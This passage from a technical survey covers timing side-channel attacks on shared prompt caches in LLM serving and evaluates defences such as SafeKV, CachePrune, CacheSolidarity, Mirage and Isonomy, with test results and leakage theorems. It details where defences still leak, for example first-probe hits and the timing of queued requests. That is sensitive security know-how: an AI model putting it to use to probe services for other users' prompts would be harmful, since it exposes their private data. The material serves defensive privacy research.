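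Those findings involved people reading prompts at the providers, which separate cache labels would not have prevented. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. A provider that deletes every prompt from its records can still reveal a cache hit while the stored keys and values remain in memory. OpenRouter is adapting the Dragos method for continuous testing, but planted credentials only reveal when someone reads and uses a prompt, so they would not detect two customers sharing a cache.

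## Tests of proposed defences

Separate caches protect customers from each other, but they delay responses by an amount that depends on the size of the model and how much text customers have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* reports that when each user had a separate cache, the first token took 2% to 9% longer to arrive with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 8% to 39% longer with the 70-billion-parameter version.

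Some proposed defences share cached text only within an account. Sun and Xiao place KVGov, the system from *Governing the KV Cache*, in this group. These designs are secure between accounts but lose every cache hit that sharing between accounts would provide. The systems below try to keep some of those hits. They all assume that the attacker is an ordinary customer with no access to the servers.

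### Sharing only text that looks harmless

SafeKV, the defence proposed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*, first treats all cached text as private, so only the sender can reuse it. It answers each prompt immediately and checks the text in the background. Simple rules search for patterns such as email addresses and account numbers, then a language model with 1 billion parameters checks what the rules let through. The large serving model rechecks cases that the smaller model classifies with low confidence, using the recent conversation as context. Text that passes becomes available to everyone. A monitor then tracks how people reuse it and makes it private again if the pattern of reuse resembles probing.

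The researchers built SafeKV on SGLang and ran it on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, using prompts with planted personal details in several languages. Their attacker could open several accounts, repeat requests and adapt them to earlier timings. In more than 94% of the test periods on average, this attacker could not reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive text.

In long chats, giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 50% on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1, compared with sharing one cache among all users. SafeKV reduced those increases to 12% and 34%. Across the workloads tested, it processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a system with separate caches.

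SafeKV's protection depends on its detector. The detector's small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary test prompts, but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where the context makes a passage sensitive. A strong serving model could raise that to over 90%, but it checks only the cases where the small model has low confidence, so the small model's confident mistakes are not corrected. *CacheSolidarity* rebuilt SafeKV from its published description, and this version left 3% of prompts with private details unprotected. The missed details included indirect ones such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

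The monitor is meant to catch such mistakes, but the paper gives two opposite rules for it. Both use the number of different users divided by the number of hits, so twenty hits give 0.1 if they come from two users and 0.9 if they come from 18. In the design section, the monitor makes text private again when this ratio is unusually high, but in the security analysis and the experiment it does so when the ratio is low. The experiment therefore supports only the low-ratio rule, under which the attacker's accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the monitor had reacted.

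SafeKV also prevents users from sharing some harmless text. Because a prefix match has to be unbroken, a name near the beginning of a prompt stops other users from reusing anything after it. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes only the sensitive tokens and shares the rest. Six of the seven researchers also worked on PromptPeek, the attack that used the order of responses.

After answering a prompt, CachePrune runs a privacy detector over it and drops the tokens that the detector marks. It then searches the remaining text for passages whose keys and values depend so little on the surrounding text that another prompt can reuse them. When a new prompt arrives, CachePrune looks for these passages at any position. In one collection of prompts with retrieved documents, users had written only 8.8% of the text, and a standard detector marked 2.3% of that part as sensitive, or 0.2%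 of the whole. Nearly all the text was therefore a candidate for sharing.

Wu and colleagues built CachePrune on vLLM and tested it on three datasets. They assumed an attacker who knows the tokenizer and learns from each probe only whether the service reused any text. Since CachePrune never shares marked tokens, this attacker cannot confirm them directly. An attacker who recovered the surrounding text could still guess them. The best available method guessed the exact wording in 2.2% of cases and the meaning in 6.4%. CachePrune reused up to 95% of tokens and cut the time to first token by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing.

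Wu and colleagues acknowledge that any sensitive token the detector misses can leak. Marking more tokens as sensitive is safer but breaks the text into pieces that are harder to reuse. Their guarantee covers only the signal that text was reused, not the leaks into answers reported in *KV-Repurpose*.

Sun, Liu and colleagues proposed SpliceDefense against their own SpliceLeak attack. It addresses timing leaks from text reused in the middle of a prompt. SafeKV and the systems below mainly protect caches that match prompts from the first token. None of the comparisons in this section included SpliceDefense, so they don't show how its overhead or protection compares.

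SafeKV and CachePrune leave cache hits on public text visible by design, although Sun and Xiao argue that these hits can be sensitive too. A privacy detector cannot identify which ones are.

### Reacting to suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity, called PrefixWall in an earlier version, records which user created each cached block and ignores the meaning of the text. When a different user hits a block for the first time, the system serves the hit and flags the last block the two prompts share. After that, other users can reuse the cached text up to that point but not the creator's text beyond it.

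Suppose two employees send the same support instructions followed by different customer names. When the second request arrives, the system flags the point where the instructions end. If a third person then correctly guesses the first customer's name, the instructions produce a cache hit but the name does not.

The system can also switch this protection off and allow full sharing when it estimates that cache hits and misses are indistinguishable at the current load and prompt length. It bases this estimate on earlier measurements of the model and GPU.

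The researchers tested CacheSolidarity on vLLM with ten simulated users, one of them an attacker trying different values in a common template. Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached text and cut latency by up to 30%. Its average performance across the workloads was within 5% to 10% of that of unprotected sharing. With protection always on, it secured 96.1% of the prompts containing private details in four public collections, compared with 97.0% for the rebuilt SafeKV.

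*CacheSolidarity* reports two gaps in its defence: it does not protect the first block of a prompt, and it serves the first cache hit by another user in full. The paper considers the second gap small because an attacker would have to guess the secret on the first try. In its tests, a language model did so for 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts, depending on the collection. The paper recommends separate caches for services that need complete protection.

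An attacker who wants to confirm a known document needs only one probe. In tests by Sun and Xiao with a 7,168-token text, the first probe gave the attacker an advantage of 0.229 under CacheSolidarity and 0.253 without any defence. Once CacheSolidarity had flagged the shared beginning, they found no leak beyond noise.

The off switch is also questionable because it considers only the response time of a cache hit, not the response times of requests queued behind it. For fast services, CacheSolidarity recommends settings that switch protection off more readily than the setting at which attacks stopped completely in its test.

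Reconstruction takes many guesses, so *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts how many different continuations each user sends after a sensitive beginning. The first gets a normal, fast response, but by default a second one soon afterwards makes Mirage delay that user's responses. The count falls over time. A doctor who quickly asks two different questions about the same record could also trigger the delay.

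Mirage still uses the cache at full speed but holds the finished response at the gateway. It uses recent traffic to estimate how long a cache miss of that length takes, then aims for a time that only about 3% of misses exceed. It shifts all later tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between them do not reveal the delay. If several delayed responses are ready at once, it releases them in random order, which addresses attacks such as PromptPeek.

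Yan and Zhang built Mirage on SGLang and ran three published attacks against models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut the success rates from 92.4% to 0.2% for the attack from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, from 59.4% to 0.4% for *InputSnatch*, and from 68.8% to zero for *OPTILEAK*.

Yan and Zhang also trained classifiers to tell delayed hits from real misses, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the timing of the whole response, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.60 on the same model. They put the remaining leak at about 0.06 on the advantage scale, but that figure comes from a test of first-token times that scored 0.53. A classifier that used only the gaps between tokens scored 0.63, which converts to 0.26 on the advantage scale. Some of that may be noise, because the way they calculated the score never gives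 a value below 0.5.

For public prompts, Mirage's median time to first token was within 1.5% of the time with unprotected sharing, while separate caches increased that time by about 45% on the largest model. On a busy server with an 8-billion-parameter model, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. A sensitive request took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 milliseconds while Mirage was delaying responses.

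Mirage is also the only system here whose developers tested it on a semantic cache. When the cache was unprotected, an attacker identified which of ten medical topics another user had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials. With an adapted version of Mirage, the rate was 4% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Yan and Zhang accept the leak from the first probe because a single guess rarely finds a secret with many possible values. Sun and Xiao's objection to CacheSolidarity also applies to Mirage. When they replayed its rule on their own timings, an account's first probe had an advantage of 0.241, while the delayed probes revealed nothing beyond noise. Since each authenticated user gets a separate allowance, the protection also depends on how well the provider controls who can open accounts.

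### Delaying every response

A service could avoid the first-probe problem by delaying hits from the start. Sun and Xiao replayed several rules on response times recorded from two busy servers and found that adding a random delay to each hit, seemingly the simplest method, did not work well. The upper bound on the attacker's advantage was still 0.124, compared with about 0.07 from noise alone.

Giving every response the same minimum time hid cache hits only when the minimum was 4.5 seconds, which added an average of 2.26 seconds per response. A fixed minimum has to cover the slowest cache misses on a busy server, so it is far longer than most requests need. Adjusting the delay to the current load reduced the average added delay to 0.98 seconds.

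### Isonomy's imagined twin

*Isonomy* (November 2026) gives each request its own release time. Sun and Xiao built it for large services in which one group of servers does the prefill and another generates the rest of the answer. All customers share one cache, but by default the system is meant to hide any reuse of text between requests, even within the same account. Customers can group requests, such as those in a single conversation, if they don't need to hide cache hits among them.

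Isonomy compares each request with a hypothetical one that has the same text and arrives at the same moment, but can use only text cached by the customer's own group. If the real request gets a cache hit that the hypothetical one would have missed, Isonomy holds the response until the hypothetical request's response would have been ready. For example, if the real response is ready after 200 milliseconds and the hypothetical one would have taken 800, the customer waits 800 milliseconds, while the GPU uses the 600 milliseconds saved to work on other requests.

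The response also shows the twin's count of cached tokens, and the customer pays the twin's price. The provider therefore keeps both the money and the computing time saved by a hidden hit.

To time the twin, Isonomy must first determine which server it would have run on. If the router favours servers that already hold a request's text in their cache, hits and misses often go to different servers with different queues. Isonomy therefore chooses the twin's server by the normal routing rule, but ignores cached text that the twin cannot use. The real request can still run on the server that holds that text.

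Sun and Xiao checked whether this step matters by timing the twin on the real request's server instead. In a test where one of two servers kept leaving and rejoining the cluster, the upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.433 with this change. With the twin on the correct server, it was 0.074, which is within the noise.

Isonomy then finds the release time in one of two ways. In prediction mode, it reconstructs the steps in which the twin would have run and estimates how long each would take from the number of tokens and their positions in the prompts. Small errors matter. If the estimate were always 5 milliseconds off and response times normally varied by about 20, a rule that simply tried to match the twin's time would give an attacker an advantage of about 0.1. Isonomy therefore adds a random margin:

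release time = the later of (the time the answer is ready) and (the twin's predicted time + a random margin)

Isonomy draws the margin from the range of its usual prediction errors, and this margin determines when it sends the responses for nearly all cache hits and most cache misses. As a result, it delays misses slightly longer than necessary. In tests without probes, it delayed hits by an average of 340 milliseconds and misses by 19.

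Execution mode replaces the estimate with a real run. A placeholder takes the twin's position in the queue and reserves the processing steps that the hit skipped. Other waiting requests use these steps if they fit, and meaningless tokens fill the rest. Isonomy releases the answer when the placeholder finishes. This mode does not need accurate predictions of the release time, but it wastes computing time whenever no suitable request is waiting.

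### How well Isonomy hid cache hits

Sun and Xiao tested both modes on vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and up to eight L40S GPUs, each acting as a server. A victim sent a long text from one account, and the attacker sent a single probe from another. The table gives the attacker's advantage from the probe's response time.

| Servers | Length of cached text in tokens | Unprotected sharing | Prediction mode | Execution mode |
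|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,168 | 0.210 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 7,168 | 0.184 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 7,168 | 0.170 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 0.980 | −0.016 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.937 | −0.004 | −0.030 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 0.929 | 0.068 | −0.020 |

The highest value with Isonomy was 0.068, compared with 0.98 without protection. The evidence is less precise for the longest texts, because those tests had only 100 to 300 probes of each kind. The 0.068 result is within the noise for a sample of that size, but its upper bound of 0.175 would also allow a modest leak. For 7,168 tokens, no upper bound exceeded 0.045.

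The attack on the shorter texts was fairly weak even without a defence, because the servers were busy. Sun and Xiao therefore repeated the analysis with each probe's time adjusted for the current load. The upper bound for 7,168 tokens on two servers rose to 0.446 without protection but stayed at about 0.02 with either mode. This test could not detect hits on 2,048 tokens even without a defence, so those results provide little evidence about Isonomy.

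Isonomy also protected requests within an account. When the attacker used the victim's account, prediction mode reduced the upper bound from 0.263 under account isolation to 0.069.

During development, the researchers found one serious leak in mixture-of-experts models, where the time a step takes also depends on which experts the text uses. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under light load, execution mode at first left the attacker an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. This fell to 0.034 or less once the filler tokens repeated the text that the cache hit had skipped. Prediction mode also needed an adjustment, after which the attacker's advantage was at most 0.023.

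Execution mode was also imperfect in a simulation of the scheduler, because a cache hit sometimes changed when a request finished. This never happened in the 12,673 scenarios where only filler tokens occupied the reserved space, but it happened in 28 of the 9,673 where other requests could use the space.

### What Isonomy costs and the condition it needs

The next table shows throughput on two servers as a share of what unprotected sharing achieved.

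| Workload | Account isolation | Prediction mode | Execution mode | No reuse at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers mostly reuse their own text | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.480 | 0.381 |
| Customers often use the same documents | 0.802 | 0.977 | 0.518 | 0.434 |
| Recorded chat traffic without account labels | Not tested | 0.984 | 0.770 | 0.720 |

Prediction mode processed about 4% more than account isolation on the first workload and about 22% more on the second, even though it protects every request, because it can still reuse text from other accounts. However, it added up to 0.25 seconds to the 90th percentile of the time to first token.

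Execution mode was much slower than account isolation when it had to hide every cache hit. But most reuse in the first workload happened within conversations. When Sun and Xiao let requests in the same conversation share the cache without hiding hits, execution mode matched the speed of unprotected sharing in a single run.

These results hold only if customers cannot observe one another's load. Isonomy delays only the response that got a cache hit, so it does not stop the attack in *Where the Savings Go*, which times the requests queued behind that one. A provider therefore needs to run Sun and Xiao's load test before relying on these results. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs showed no visible load within the limits described earlier, but a company with one or two servers probably could not assume the same.

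Execution mode also affects other requests because a cache hit can let a waiting request run early. Sun and Xiao ran an attack targeting this effect, and its advantage was at most 0.027.

Isonomy also does not cover servers that handle both prefill and decode, or small differences in the answers themselves. The tests used at most eight real servers. Sun and Xiao estimate from simulations that in a cluster of 4,096 servers, where far more text would be available for reuse, prediction mode would keep about 85% of unprotected throughput. It would skip some cache hits because finishing before the twin would be too uncertain.

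### Why the reported results do not form a ranking

Sun and Xiao compared several defences on the same two-server cluster with a 7,168-token text. The table shows upper bounds on the advantage of one probe. A dash in the third column means the defence treats first and later probes alike.

| Defence | First probe | Later probes | Average delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – | None |
| CacheSolidarity | 0.262 | 0.052 | Not reported |
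| Mirage | 0.257 | 0.029 | 1.60 seconds if it delayed every prefix |
| Same or load-based minimum time | At most 0.058 | – | 0.98 to 2.78 seconds |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.021 | – | 0.17 seconds |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 0.020 | – | Cost appears as lower throughput |

This test is the closest to a direct comparison, but Isonomy's developers, Sun and Xiao, ran it on the task they designed Isonomy for, whereas CacheSolidarity and Mirage mainly try to stop reconstruction. Sun and Xiao also applied Mirage's rule to recorded timings instead of running Mirage itself, and chose values for settings that are not specified in the Mirage paper. The test did not include SafeKV or CachePrune.

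The figures in the original papers are even harder to compare because they measure different things. SafeKV's 94% is a share of test periods, CacheSolidarity's 96% is a share of prompts, and Mirage's success rates count recovered secrets. A system can do well on all three measures and still reveal a known document to the first person who probes for it.

The speed figures also use different baselines. SafeKV's factor of 2.66 and Mirage's 1.6 are relative to separate caches for each user, CachePrune's 4.5 is relative to no sharing, and Isonomy's 0.984 is relative to full sharing. The throughput lost to the same defence also varies with the workload. Account isolation reduced throughput by 5.5% on one of Sun and Xiao's workloads and by 19.8% on the other. In one of the workloads used to test CacheSolidarity, users shared text with each other but never repeated their own, so separate caches produced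 no hits.

Hardware can also change how the defences rank. SafeKV's small detection model took about 0.12 seconds per prompt in its developers' tests but 2.6 seconds in the rebuilt version, where it shared one GPU with a 13-billion-parameter model. In that set-up, SafeKV had the lowest hit rate of all the systems. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a separate GPU for the detector, SafeKV came close to CacheSolidarity.

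## What can be proved about hiding cache hits

Experiments can show that a defence leaks, but they can't show that it will withstand attacks the testers didn't try. A proof covers those attacks too, as long as its assumptions hold. The main proofs about hiding cache hits come from two November 2026 papers by Sun and Xiao. *Where the Savings Go* proves a limit on what any defence can achieve, and the later paper, *Isonomy*, gives a condition under which a simpler defence is enough.

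### What it means to hide a hit

Two possible versions of the same day on a shared service differ only in what Alice sends. In one, she sends a contract that other customers also use. In the other, she sends an equally long random text that nobody else has. The service completely hides Alice's use of the contract if no other customer can tell which version of the day they are in.

Sun and Xiao count everything those customers can observe: the content and arrival time of each piece of each answer, reported token counts, errors, refusals and bills. The requirement covers all the customers' requests for as long as Alice's text could remain in the cache, so it is not enough to make the request that hits the cache look like a miss.

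Response times vary by chance, so the formal version compares probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

distance = the largest value, over all events, of |probability if the text is cached − probability if it is not|

In this invented example, an observer sees only roughly when a reply arrives.

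| Reply arrives | Text cached | Text not cached |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 30% |
| In the middle | 30% | 30% |
| Late | 20% | 40% |

An observer who answers "cached" after an early reply has a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The difference between these rates, 0.2, is the observer's advantage. No other rule does better, so 0.2 is also the total variation distance, which always equals the advantage of the best possible test. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) introduced advantage as a measure for a related problem, inferring whether a model's training data contained a particular record.

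A service is then secure with leakage *e* if, for every pattern of traffic, every victim and every group of other accounts within the provider's rate limits:

distance between what the group observes with the victim's shared texts and with random texts in their place ≤ *e*

"Every pattern of traffic" includes the case where nobody else is using the server, because an attacker can wait for a quiet moment. Sun and Xiao also define a version that replaces one text at a time, which corresponds to a single membership test.

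A limit on membership inference also limits how well an observer can guess which text a user sent. Suppose an observer knows that Alice sent one of four equally likely drafts of the same length that differ in one passage. If the advantage for that passage is at most 0.01, the probability distributions of what the observer sees differ by at most 0.02 between any two drafts. The bound doubles because the proof compares each of the two drafts with a random text. The observer's best guess is then right at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 26.5% of the time, compared with 25% without any leak.

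### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

The central theorem of *Where the Savings Go* limits how much of a shared cache's benefit can reach customers for a given amount of leakage. If *k* other accounts hold a text and the advantage is at most *e*, a customer's average benefit from their copies satisfies:

mean benefit ≤ *R* × *k* × *e*

Here *R* is the difference in benefit between the best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose Bob treats any delay above 1 second as 1 second, so *R* is 1 second. If ten other accounts hold the text and *e* is 0.001, their copies can save Bob at most 1 second × 10 × 0.001 = 10 milliseconds on average, or nothing if *e* is zero.

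The proof replaces the text with random text in one of the ten accounts. The security definition covers this change, with Bob as the observer, so the distribution of what he sees changes by at most *e*. Repeating the replacement in the other nine accounts brings the total change to at most 10*e*, and nobody else then holds the text. This can shift the average of any quantity by at most 10*e* times its range. The proof does not depend on how the defence works, so the limit applies to any design that meets the definition.

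The limit is much stricter for rare texts than for popular ones. If only one other firm holds a contract, Bob can save at most 1 millisecond on average at the same leakage, while a 1,024-token hit saved about 68 milliseconds in the laboratory. If 1,000 accounts use the same instructions, the limit is one second, which rules out nothing. The theorem therefore allows for sharing very popular text with little leakage per account, but does not supply a method. One idea from file storage is to share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. Sun and Xiao object that an attacker with enough accounts can reach that number alone.

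Discounts count as benefits too, because customers see their bills. But the definition covers only the time during which a text can stay in the cache, so it still allows a provider to lower prices for everyone later. The theorem also applies only to customers within the assumed rate limits. It is an open question whether a provider could give the benefit to larger customers and hide it from the rest.

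### Why random delays must be so long

Researchers knew about this conflict in ordinary job queues long before language models. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) showed that serving jobs in order of arrival lets one user learn another's pattern of jobs completely. Serving jobs in batches hid more but added delay.

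*Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) studies schedulers that follow fixed rules and never idle while work is waiting. It proves that every such scheduler reveals at least half of the information in the arrival pattern of a user who sends very few jobs. Giving each user fixed time slots reveals nothing about this pattern, but leaves the machine idle whenever a slot's owner has no work.

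With a shared prompt cache, the signal is instead the time a hit saves for every request queued behind it. Random delays blur this signal but don't remove it, because an observer with several affected requests can average their times. Averaging 16 independent delays with a spread of 20 milliseconds reduces the spread to 5 milliseconds.

Sun and Xiao proved how long the delays must be. For delays that follow an exponential distribution, an observer who compares *k* affected requests with *k* unaffected ones can achieve:

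advantage ≥ 1 − exp(−*k* × time saved ÷ (2 × mean delay))

With *k* = 8, reducing this value to 0.1 requires a mean delay of about 38 times the time a cache hit saves. If a hit saves 69 milliseconds, the service would have to delay every response by an average of 2.6 seconds.

In a test that added exponential delays to response times recorded from an idle server, an attacker who used simple averages had an advantage of 0.1 when the delays were 9 to 16 times the time a cache hit saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. KVGov, the system from *Governing the KV Cache*, used noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which stopped a simulated attack based on a single request's response time. With the same noise, the attack through other requests still had an advantage of at least 0.986 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more.

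The formula assumes that each response gets an independent delay. Delays that depend on each other are harder to average out, and Sun and Xiao do not resolve some cases, such as adding the same delay to every response after a certain moment.

### Exact hiding on one machine, and its price

Zero leakage is possible in principle on a single server. In Sun and Xiao's construction, the provider runs a second copy of the scheduler that treats every hit on another account's text as a miss. This copy runs no model and only keeps a timetable. The real engine skips the cached work but releases every answer, error and bill according to that timetable. The construction covers the whole server, so requests queued behind a hit are not answered any sooner either, whereas Isonomy applies a similar idea to one request at a time.

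Suppose a step takes between 150 and 155 milliseconds without a cache hit, so the timetable allows 155. If a hit lets the GPU finish in 90 milliseconds, it waits another 65. If a step without a hit takes 152, it waits another 3. Customers see 155 milliseconds in both cases. The provider can use the idle time to save energy or do its own work, but not to answer customers sooner.

The padding is necessary because the provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. Another theorem shows that many designs cannot avoid this cost. It applies to a server fully occupied with prefill, whose provider keeps the normal scheduling order, skips cached work, and hides the hits only by pausing or holding back answers. If such a design leaks nothing, then in the case where every step is as fast as the provider considers possible:

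mean added delay ≥ the sum of the timing uncertainties of all earlier steps that could have contained a hit

The sum starts when the server last became busy and includes only kinds of step that the server has not run before. It includes a step even if no cache hit occurs in it, because pausing only after real hits would reveal them.

The total time lost to pauses therefore keeps growing, while each hit saves time only once. Sun and Xiao illustrate this with uncertainties of 0.13% to 16% of a full step. If every step could contain a hit, the pauses would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. More frequent hits would save more time for the same total pause. A provider that can predict step times exactly, or learn them from steps that recur, would also lose less time. The theorem does not cover designs that reorder requests or fill the gap with substitute work,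 such as Isonomy's execution mode, which does both.

A small test of such timetables showed how precise they must be. The researchers ran the matrix calculations of an 8-billion-parameter model on an L40S GPU and released each step's results at a fixed deadline. An observer could detect skipped work with an advantage of 0.98 when the deadline had no safety margin, and 0.55 when the margin was 2%. They found no leak at 5%, but a repeat of the test with different calibration showed leaks at 3%, 5% and 7%. The GPU ran faster after a rest, and the release timer's error, about 10 microseconds on average, also depended on how long the GPU had been idle.

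### What the theorems imply for published defences

Sun and Xiao used these results to reassess published defences in four overlapping classes. Some of these defences were only suggestions in attack papers, so the researchers often tested an idealized version that hides more than a real implementation could.

| Class of defence | What customers can still observe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the hit request look like a miss | Requests behind it finish earlier | Advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on idle servers |
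| Add random delays to all responses | The time saved, after averaging | About 0.99 with KVGov's noise |
| Share less text, or react to suspected probes | Hits on any text that customers still share | 0.98 for the first hit under CacheSolidarity |
| Keep the whole saving inside the service | Nothing if the timing is exact, otherwise small errors | From no detectable leak to 0.98 in the timetable test |

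The third class includes SafeKV, CachePrune and CacheSolidarity. Detecting suspicious behavior gives no guarantee, because an attacker's traffic can have the same form as an honest customer's, and a rule that ignores the text must then treat both the same way.

CacheSolidarity's records created another leak. Its flags depend on where the victim's text first matched someone else's, and they determine how much of a later prompt the server reuses. Sun and Xiao detected this effect with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, after fixing a bug in the public code and keeping protection always on. Their *Isonomy* tests did not show this leak, but in those tests other customers had already triggered a flag before the victim sent anything.

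In the fourth class, an older method called predictive mitigation releases responses on a predicted schedule and slows the schedule after each wrong prediction. Replayed on records from an idle server, it kept the advantage below 0.1 for hits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, with responses only 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with separate caches. It did much worse on busy servers, where its guarantee reached 0.1 in only two of eight tests, with each response delayed by more than half a second.

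The comparison does not include Mirage, for which Yan and Zhang proved a different kind of guarantee. Their theorem concerns the number of probes needed to reconstruct a secret. If the secret has *H* bits of uncertainty, *n* probes get normal responses, and each later probe has an advantage of at most *d*, then recovering it with almost no errors requires:

number of probes ≥ *n* + (*H* − *n*) ÷ *d*

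Finding one of 65,536 equally likely secrets (16 bits) takes at least 251 probes with one normal response and *d* = 0.06. The formula counts one bit for each normal response, but Yan and Zhang note that the response's timing can reveal more by showing how much of the text matched.

They also prove that repeating a delayed probe *r* times gives an advantage of at most 1 − (1 − *d*)^*r*, if the repetitions are independent. With *d* = 0.06 and 20 repetitions, this limit is 0.71, too high to be reassuring on its own. Their classifier's advantage was far below this limit with 20 repetitions, but a better classifier could exist. Both results cover only the timing of the probe's own answer.

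### When other requests reveal little

*Isonomy* approaches the problem from the opposite direction. Instead of asking how to hide a hit from every other request, Sun and Xiao ask how much those requests can reveal in the first place. They define a request's load visibility as the total variation distance between what other requests observe when it is present and when it is absent. Their theorem states:

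advantage from other requests ≤ load visibility of a hit + load visibility of a miss

If other customers can detect a request that hits the cache with an advantage of at most 0.02, and one that misses with an advantage of at most 0.03, they can tell the hit from the miss with an advantage of at most 0.05. This follows from the triangle inequality, because both detection advantages are measured against the same service without the request. The bound holds for any scheduler and any number of servers.

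On a small laboratory server, load visibility can be close to 1 for both cases. The limit is then close to 2, which rules nothing out because an advantage cannot exceed 1. The live tests of three commercial services gave limits low enough to be useful, at least for the routes and timing statistics they covered.

The two papers are consistent because they consider different conditions. The security definition in *Where the Savings Go* includes the worst case, in which an attacker's requests wait directly behind a cache hit on an otherwise idle server. *Isonomy* assumes a service where that rarely happens and protects the response to the request that hits the cache. Neither result shows that delaying only that response is enough on every server or that it fails on every server.

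Isonomy is also consistent with the theorem on benefits. A customer whose request hits another group's text gets no faster answer, but other customers may wait less because the GPU has less work. That benefit must leak some information. If 1,000 accounts share text, delays range over 10 seconds and the average saving is 0.5 seconds, the theorem requires a leakage of at least 0.5 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 0.00005. A leak that small would be very hard to measure, but the actual leak could be larger.

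Observers can also learn more by combining timings than from each one separately. Suppose a fair coin determines the timing of both the probe and another request, so that both are early or both are late after a hit, while one is early and the other late after a miss. Each time alone is equally likely to be early or late in either case, but comparing the two shows with certainty whether there was a hit. Isonomy's theorem therefore has a stricter version for observers who combine the two. It adds up the probabilities that the request changes anything the others observe. The live tests did not measure these probabilities directly.

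### Assumptions that real services may break

| Assumption | Where the proofs need it | How a service may break it |
|---|---|---|
| The content of answers does not affect the victim's answer lengths or later requests | Security definition and the theorem on benefits | People react to what they read, and answers usually end when the model finishes |
| The service reads text only to look it up in the cache | Limit on guessing between drafts | Content filters, semantic caches and some routers also read it |
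| The amount and arrangement of work determine step times, apart from unrelated noise | Exact hiding and the cost of padding | Mixture-of-experts models take different times for different text, and GPUs can speed up after idling |
| One server handles all requests | Exact hiding | Large services use many |
| The service releases answers exactly on time | Exact hiding | Timers have small errors that can depend on the load |
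| A long added prompt is at least as visible as a hit | Applying the load tests to cache hits | A hit may take another route or change the order of other requests |
| An answer depends only on its own request | Exact hiding | Other requests in the batch can change how the engine rounds numbers |

The last assumption has become easier to meet. Engines can use batch-invariant calculations, which give a request the same result whatever else is in its batch. Sun and Xiao write that vLLM 0.26 lacks them, but *BlockLock* (2026) tested a batch-invariant mode for vLLM and found that it more than doubled latency. *LLM-42* (January 2026) described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

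Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, have since reported a much smaller slowdown. Detent holds constant the few batch-dependent values that an engine uses to choose its calculations. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. They designed it for reproducible evaluation and training, and it does not hide the timing of cache hits.
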